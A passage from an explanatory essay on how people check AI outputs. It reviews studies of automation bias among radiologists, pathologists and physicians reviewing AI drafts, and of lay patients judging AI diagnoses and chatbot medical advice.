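Some of the resulting changes are necessary; for example, the database may offer different standard portions for almond milk. But the model might also cut the rice from 150 g to 130 g or relabel the courgettes as cucumber.

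Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other three entries has a 5% chance of getting worse whenever the model rebuilds the record. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so roughly one milk correction in seven would damage another entry. The damage has the same effect as a false correction, but the user didn't make it and has little reason to look for it, because she has already read the list once and the entry she cared about is now right.

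Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't count how often it happened. Their nutrient totals can't show it, since a total can improve while one entry gets worse. They suggest highlighting the entries that changed, or letting users accept each change separately. An app could also leave entries the user didn't mention as they were unless the user approves a change. That would work for the milk but not for a comment such as "I had two helpings", which affects the whole plate. When the user knows an exact value, such as 240 g of rice from a kitchen scale, typing it into the field is simpler and leaves the other entries alone.

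### The same screen several times a day

An easy correction doesn't help if the user has stopped reading the screen. People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Most of the evidence for habituation to on-screen messages comes from software warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

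In a field experiment published in 2018 as *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had students install and rate three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They first passed a quiz on these permissions, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

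The 102 students in the analysis refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end. They saw an average of fewer than five permission screens a day, about as many confirmation screens as someone logging three meals and a snack or two would see. More than a third of the screens contained a risky permission, so a shortage of risky permissions didn't cause the decline.

Some students saw a warning screen that changed its colours, symbols or animation each time, and their attention lasted longer. Their odds of refusing a risky app fell by about 1.2% with each additional screen, compared with about 2.7% for students who saw the ordinary design. Refusals also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings.

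Habituation may not explain all of the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, so they may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Students may also have grown bored with the study and wanted to finish the daily task. Both could happen in a food log too, where the woman sees no consequence when she accepts the wrong milk.

Users may still overlook errors in a list of foods even though the list changes from meal to meal, unlike a typical warning, which keeps much the same wording. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession and then saw it with different contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In another experiment, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. Someone who eats the same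 breakfast every day may be especially likely to miss an occasional error in the app's list.

People can also bring the habit of accepting prompts from other software. *Trained to accept* describes an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a typical licence agreement, the more readily they accepted it. A food app that puts a large green button under a block of small text might have the same problem from a user's first day.

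Not all the evidence points to fatigue. Farronato and colleagues showed cookie banners to half of their volunteers at most once every 10 minutes and to the other half at most once an hour. Over a week, this made no significant difference to what people chose. But most people have closed hundreds of cookie banners before, so the volunteers may already have been paying little attention when the study began. Many people also have a fixed preference about tracking and can apply it without reading the banner, whereas nobody can check a list of foods without reading it.

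### Careful records and missing meals

Making users check more carefully can also lead them to log less. Based on the Emory times, someone who logs four times a day and corrects every entry would spend about 30 minutes a week with search and edit, or 23 minutes with the prototype. Accepting everything would take a minute or two.

A food diary with more errors can be more useful if it is also more complete. Suppose a thorough check leaves 5% of logged meals wrong but leads a user to log only 60 meals out of 100. She ends up with 57 right, 3 wrong and 40 missing. If a quick check leaves 10% wrong but she logs 90 meals, she has 81 right, 9 wrong and 10 missing. A dietitian looking for patterns over a month would probably prefer the second diary. But when the log is used to dose insulin, accurate records of other meals don't make up for an error that leads to a wrong dose.

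The missing meals are also unlikely to be random. A packaged sandwich takes one tap to confirm, while a home-made curry may need five corrections, so a tired user will probably skip the curry. Her diary would then overstate the share of packaged food in her diet. Apps are often least accurate on the same complicated meals, so a strict confirmation step could make the logged entries more accurate but the diary less representative.

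It is unclear how much correction work contributes to people giving up logging. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people struggled with ambiguous database entries and found repeated logging hard to sustain. In their study, participants rated their intention to use the prototype every day at 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for search and edit, but these ratings came from a single session of about 40 minutes with someone else's meals. Use of SNAQ fell during its three-week trial, though not necessarily because of correction work. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to easier or harder corrections and follow them for months, counting both errors and meals left unlogged.

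Another way to reduce the work is to ask fewer questions. Farronato and colleagues estimated that choosing cookie settings once for the whole browser would benefit users much more than the best possible banner on each site, mainly because it would save them time. A food app could likewise ask the woman once whether she usually drinks unsweetened almond milk and use that answer whenever it detects a glass of something white. She would no longer have to correct the milk at every lunch, but she would need to notice when the app recorded almond milk on a day she drank something else.

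## Why clinicians approve wrong outputs

In controlled experiments, radiologists, pathologists and family doctors have all approved wrong outputs, sometimes after reaching the right answer on their own. They did so even though clinicians have more reason to check than someone logging a meal, since they are trained to recognise many errors and a patient may suffer if they miss one.

### Following a suggested category

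In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
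|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers repaired about 20% of the wrong suggestions and turned about 20% of the right ones into wrong ratings. At those rates, they would get about 62% of the 40 test mammograms right, which is worse than the 70% they would get by copying every suggestion. The very experienced readers would get about 71%. (Some of these false corrections were probably disagreements between neighbouring categories, which matter less than a missed cancer.)

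The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. The study didn't compare these results with reading without AI, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made that comparison in a different experiment. On cases with inaccurate AI output, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with the output, a much smaller but still substantial loss of 10 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

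Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had.

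### Searching less where the software shows nothing

Software that marks suspicious areas can also mislead clinicians by leaving an area unmarked. Unlike a suggested category, a missing mark gives them nothing to disagree with.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen many cases that the system got wrong, including 14 cancers it failed to mark. The median share of those 14 cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

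These are errors of omission, like the cooking oil missing from the lunch record. With AI, the readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47), but this 6% drop seems unlikely to account for the loss of nearly half the detected cancers. Readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and taken the lack of an AI mark as evidence that it was harmless. That inference would be sensible if the system rarely missed anything, but it missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test.

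On cases where the system marked something harmless, the readers correctly passed 39% as normal with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers marked something on it as suspicious when working alone, but only two did with AI.

One possible explanation is that dismissing a false mark is easier than noticing a missing one. Another is that readers had become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise the share of normal cases they called normal. The study can't rule this out because no group read the cases twice without AI.

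Research on older detection software suggests that it can harm the performance of good readers most. In an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. Readers who rely on the software's marks do less of their own searching, and more is lost when the reader is an expert. Experience gave some protection in the 2023 experiment, but there the software offered an explicit category that an expert could reject.

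### Pulled towards a number

When the output is a number, a clinician can shift their own estimate partway toward it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit per image.

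The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

But the experts also moved towards estimates that were wrong. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. This could matter for the patient, because one kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage and sends a sample with too few, the test may miss a mutation.

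The AI looks less helpful when judged by that 25% threshold. Experts followed it across the threshold to the wrong side 38 times and to the correct side 29 times. An aid can therefore reduce the average error and still cause more bad decisions than it prevents, if the errors it causes tend to fall near a threshold.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This understates how often experts gave way when they had been right and the AI was wrong, because many of the 560 assessments did not meet both conditions. But visual estimates vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the 38 would probably have crossed the threshold anyway. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how many.

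Time pressure from a ten-second countdown raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Time pressure in pathology usually comes from a full day's queue, which a ten-second countdown only roughly reproduces.

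Moving towards the AI's number can be sensible, as with the two estimates of the rice. But this model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts relied on it less when its estimates were poor, but they still moved towards them.

### When the software repeats the reader's mistake

A clinician who has made a mistake is unlikely to object when the software makes the same one. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this false confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong decision after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study.

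Sometimes a doctor has already made a wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and the AI agrees with it. The AI didn't cause the error, but the doctor loses a chance to reconsider. The agreement also makes the diagnosis look better supported than it is.

When a doctor and a model agree, their answer is less likely to be right if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose the doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and the model does so 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so an answer they agree on is right about 97% of the time. If the model fails only on cases that the doctor also gets wrong, both are right in 80% of cases and both are wrong in 10%. An answer they agree on is then right only 89% of the time, but the doctor can't tell from the agreement alone which situation applies.

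Rosbach and colleagues (2024) also looked for false confirmation in the tumour-cell experiment. When the AI's wrong estimate was within 15 points of the expert's own, experts gave it more than twice the weight they gave their own (0.60 compared with 0.25). When the estimates were further apart, experts gave the two similar weight. Experts were also more confident when the estimates were close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

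The weights are hard to trust, though, because two numbers that are close together are difficult to separate statistically. The analysis also kept close cases only if the expert's final answer was wrong in the same direction as before, which excludes experts who corrected their error. The difference in confidence is more plausible, although close agreement may also be more common on easier images.

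Clinicians who type their own theory into a language model before asking for its analysis can get false confirmation of that theory. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model analysed the case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses lacked the right one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without the clinician's reasoning. For GPT-4o, the drop was 29.8 points.

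The models also repeated next steps from the misleading notes that expert raters had judged could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting 11%. Newer models have since replaced all three models, and the configurations with more reasoning mostly kept the right diagnosis. But when a model does repeat a clinician's mistaken idea, the mistake is hard to spot because it looks like independent analysis.

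Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a similar pattern with real clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may partly be getting their own opinion back.

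### Trained physicians and wrong answers

The AI in that trial still helped overall. The 70 clinicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering and 85% when they saw its answer first. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 12.

The result depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70%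 of participants consulted the recommendations.

Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free ones. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the difference between these averages. The flawed recommendations still misled physicians who had taken the training course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

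People may also be unable to tell when advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that automation bias, unlike fatigue, comes without warning signs.

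### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians have less reason to suspect an error when signing off on a routine message than when making a difficult diagnosis. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

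The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians, each reviewing four flawed replies, missed two-thirds of the errors on average. About 53 of the 80 flawed replies would have gone to patients with the error still in them. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five addressed the missed ketoacidosis.

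Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited the draft and left the error in. A physician may improve the tone of a reply without asking whether the advice is right. Edits are therefore weak evidence that a physician checked the content, even though researchers often use the amount of editing to measure how clinicians work with drafts.

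The rarity of errors can't explain much of this, because more than a fifth of the drafts had them. Trust may explain more, since in a survey afterwards 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. But no group wrote replies without a draft, so it is unclear how many errors the drafts caused. A physician who didn't know the current vaccine guidance would have got that reply wrong anyway. That is less likely in the ketoacidosis case, where a plausible draft about a stomach virus may have stopped physicians from considering other explanations.

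Clinicians in everyday practice seem less willing to accept AI-drafted replies to patients. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used.

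Rejecting more drafts doesn't show that clinicians catch more errors. A doctor might reject a draft because it is too long or because a phone call would be quicker. To learn how many dangerous drafts clinicians approve, researchers would have to examine the drafts they sent.

Checking also uses up the time that drafts are meant to save. This problem came up in a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Doctors who verify every claim against the patient's chart may finish no sooner than if they had written the reply themselves, so the drafts save the most time for those who hardly check them.

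### AI-written visit notes

Many clinics now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. The doctor who signs the note was in the room and knows what the patient said, which helps them check the draft.

*For the record* reports that clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. The figures appear to come from a 2018 study of 217 dictated notes, where they are the percentages of notes with at least one such error. In that study, professional transcriptionists corrected the text before the doctors signed it. The result shows that careful review can work, but a doctor checking notes alone between appointments may do much worse.

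Dictation errors are easier to recognise than many errors in an AI-written note because the doctor composed the sentences, so a wrong word stands out. An AI-written note can be fluent and still omit a symptom the patient mentioned once. The review reports that clinically important errors persist in simulations and that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half of editing. Doctors who leave the notes until evening avoid interruptions, but they have to check some of them against their memory of visits that morning. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Doctors who no longer write their notes may therefore remember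 less of the visit when they check the draft.

None of this shows how often clinicians catch errors in everyday use. Measuring that would require comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits, or planting errors in drafts as Biro and colleagues did.

### Denials signed in seconds

Sometimes the pace of work leaves clinicians no time to examine outputs. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to review payment claims. Software flagged claims for tests that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

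Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine tests, used simple sorting technology instead of AI, and reviewed claims only after patients had received care.

Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to the check. Nobody can open a medical record and judge it at 1.2 seconds per claim, so better training or a clearer screen wouldn't help. Cigna might be able to justify automatically denying cheap tests when the billing code is wrong, if appealing were easy. But then the software is making the decision, and the doctor only signs off on it.

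### When clinicians hold out

Clinicians do often resist wrong advice. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists rejected deliberately wrong recommendations in about two-thirds of cases. The pathology experts were also reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right.

Some studies find that AI improves both attention and accuracy. The Radiological Society of North America reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at real lesions. They also spent less time looking at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

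Looking less at unmarked areas helps when the AI's marks are right, but would likely cause missed cancers when marks are missing, as they were in the English study. Pesapane compares that study with another in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists, and attributes the difference to the person using the AI. The choice of cases seems a simpler explanation. The 39% figure comes only from cancers that the AI had missed, whereas a study of overall performance also includes cases in which it helped, so the same radiologist could produce both results.

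Already having an answer also seems to help clinicians reject a wrong output. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. In 120 assessments where the model was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis in 26. They had also been right without the model in 22 of those, and went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in the other four. Clinicians who reject a wrong output may often be keeping their own answer without having found an error in the model's.

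Clinicians who keep their own answer will sometimes reject good advice too. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The specialists may have had little room to improve, or they may have given the suggestions too little weight.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to software more as its output became harder to verify. A radiologist can decide within seconds that a marked spot is harmless, but confirming that an unmarked breast contains no cancer means searching the whole image again, which is the work the software was supposed to reduce.

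### Losing the skill to check

If checking an AI's output depends on having one's own answer, clinicians could get worse at it as they work less often without AI. AHRQ raises this concern, known as deskilling, but offers no measurements. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes similar warnings about trainees, drawn largely from opinion pieces and surveys.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on screen. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after.

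The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only about three months on either side of the change. But the study was observational and the two periods involved different patients, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to highlight something. If so, they might recover quickly with practice, though recovery could take much longer if they had lost the skill itself.

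Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In the tumour-cell experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but they had gained most of their experience without it. Nobody yet knows whether 15 years of approving an AI's estimates would make someone as good at rejecting a wrong one.

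## When patients are asked to judge a diagnosis or medical advice

When clinicians reject a wrong output, they are often keeping an answer they had already reached, whereas a patient who asks an app about a rash usually has no answer of her own.

Suppose the woman with the lunch photographs a red patch on her forearm, and an app displays "contact dermatitis, harmless" above a "Looks right?" button. She could tell the food app whether the white grains on her plate were rice because she had cooked them. She also knows that the rash appeared yesterday, that it itches, and that she started a new antibiotic on Monday. But she doesn't know whether a dangerous rash would look different or whether the antibiotic matters, so she can't tell whether "harmless" is right.

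She would also have trouble correcting an error. She can replace whole milk with almond milk, but if she rejects contact dermatitis, she has no other diagnosis to enter. The best she can do is see a doctor, which is safe but requires an appointment, and she first needs some reason to doubt the diagnosis on the screen.

### An explanation in place of evidence

The app could add that the patch has a clear edge and no blisters. She can see both on her arm, but she has to trust the app that they indicate a harmless rash.

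Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such explanations sway people in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, once with AI and once without. An image classifier supplied the AI answers, and the researchers selected the images so that it was right on 10 of the 12 for every participant. Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023.

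| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are percentage points. Of the four versions, the written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The AI was right five times out of six, so they still had the largest average benefit, though the overall differences between versions were not statistically significant.

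Averaged over all four versions, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but the classifier alone was right on 83.3% of these images. When participants overruled it, they were wrong more often than right, so their checking raised the error rate from about 17% to 24%. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern where the model was better than the person.

The two possible errors also differ in seriousness. A patient who wrongly accepts that her melanoma is a mole may delay treatment, while one who wrongly accepts that her mole is a melanoma has a frightening wait for an appointment.

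The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support each one, even when it was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the reason given was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A participant who compared this with the photograph could easily have agreed. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented features, but often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present. Checking the photograph therefore gave people little protection against wrong diagnoses. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

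A fluent answer can also discourage people from looking at evidence they could understand. In *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that one of them searched for a gallstone diet and got an AI summary describing one that would supposedly get rid of the stones. The summary cited a Mayo Clinic article that called the remedy ineffective and risky. Anyone who opened the link could have found the error, but a clear summary with a respectable citation gives readers little reason to open it.

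### Why the physicians held steady

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. But the physicians had a different and much harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points even if they had followed all the wrong advice.

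Better evidence that experience helped comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of students than physicians were right only on cases where the AI was right. But more physicians also followed the AI in this way when they saw its answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, which is consistent with the experiments in which clinicians approved wrong outputs.

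Among the public, participants who answered incorrectly every time the AI was wrong had been less accurate without AI than the other participants (65.8% compared with 72.5%). This suggests that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead, but each person saw only two wrong AI answers, so this is a crude way to identify people who defer to AI.

Unlike patients, participants in the experiment looked at photographs of strangers whose medical history they didn't know. A patient might know that her mole had changed since the spring, which could matter more than anything in a single photograph.

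### Judging written advice

Patients often have to judge written advice without a picture to compare it with. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, where doctors answer online. GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote alternative answers. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low.

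In one experiment, 96 people read answers from doctors and AI without knowing who had written each one. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their approval was therefore almost no evidence that an AI answer was accurate. If they had judged all 150 AI answers at these rates, high-accuracy answers would have made up about 58% of those they approved, compared with 56% of the full set.

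The study, published in *NEJM AI*, is weaker evidence that people prefer bad AI advice to good medical advice. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians rated it "maybe", so the category included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some clumsily written, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. Six other physicians, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy either. Participants were also imagining themselves as the patient. The study used GPT-3, which makes more mistakes than current models.

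Lay people did better in Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026), a survey in which 115 people judged 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and fever in a child. When judging the five replies that the researchers had labelled inaccurate, participants rejected the advice 58% of the time, accepted it 23% of the time and were otherwise neutral. They rejected the accurate replies 14% of the time.

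Most people know something about heartburn, and 76.5% of participants rejected the wrong advice about it, compared with 58.3% for the rash and 41.7% for headaches with visual disturbance. So the woman with the red patch may have some ability to recognize wrong advice, especially if it is plainly bad. But no clinician checked which replies were accurate, and some of the wrong ones may have been easier to spot than a real chatbot's errors. The wording of the replies made little difference. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its phrasing was tentative.

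### When the app agrees with a guess

Some patients have a diagnosis in mind before they open the app. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested the effect of a spoken recommendation that confirms or contradicts that guess. Each of 81 participants read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis and chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations in advance so that half agreed with the participant's initial choice and half contradicted it.

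Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the voice agreed, and fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 when it contradicted them. The results did not differ significantly between a warm, human-like voice with breaths and hesitations and a flat, mechanical one.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the lopsided change in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits an existing belief. But a person without this bias could respond in much the same way. Suppose she gives her first choice of diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and the other two options 20% each. She also believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and, when it is wrong, picks either wrong option equally often. If the AI agrees with her, the chance that she is right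 rises to 92%. If it recommends another diagnosis, that one becomes the most likely, at 67%. She should then switch, and would be slightly more confident than she was at the start.

Participants who switched diagnoses were slightly more confident in the new one than they had been in the old one (by 0.24 points), while those who kept their own became less confident (by 0.36 points). This looks like ordinary trust in the AI, but the scripted advice didn't deserve that trust, and participants had no way of knowing that.

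The researchers didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether people became more or less accurate. Most participants were under 35, and none was judging their own symptoms. Still, a patient who wrongly thinks her rash is harmless, and whose app gives the same answer, will probably become more confident and less likely to see a doctor. Pathologists and other doctors also experienced this false confirmation, but a patient at home may have no colleague or later test to correct the mistake.

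### Right answers that patients don't take away

People can also reach a wrong answer using a good model, even when the model's answers aren't misleading. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three chatbots or their usual source at home, which was most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They then chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all models from 2024.

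When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

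In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, so about a quarter of the right answers were lost before the user had anything to accept or reject. This happened partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

Even when the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of users included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were not much better at choosing among the suggestions than someone picking at random.

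People in the skin experiment lost accuracy by following a wrong answer, but here many passed over a right answer on the screen or never gave the model the information it needed to find one. A "Looks right?" button at the end would do little to fix either problem. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, as did the woman who photographed her paella once.

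The 94.9% figure may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favors long lists, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. Users were also working from a written description of someone else's illness, so they had to remember symptoms that a real patient would feel. On the other hand, people may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2026 experiment in which participants wrote poorer symptom reports when they believed an AI would read them. The effect was moderate, but improving the model's medical knowledge would not remove it.

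### Would current models do better?

Current models are much stronger than the three that Bean and colleagues used. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six frontier models chose an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of tests on 60 written cases. The cases differ from Bean and colleagues' ten, so the result isn't directly comparable with their 56.3%, and no patients took part. When the models received sparse descriptions in everyday language, their errors shifted towards underestimating urgency. Many of the UK participants also gave sparse descriptions.

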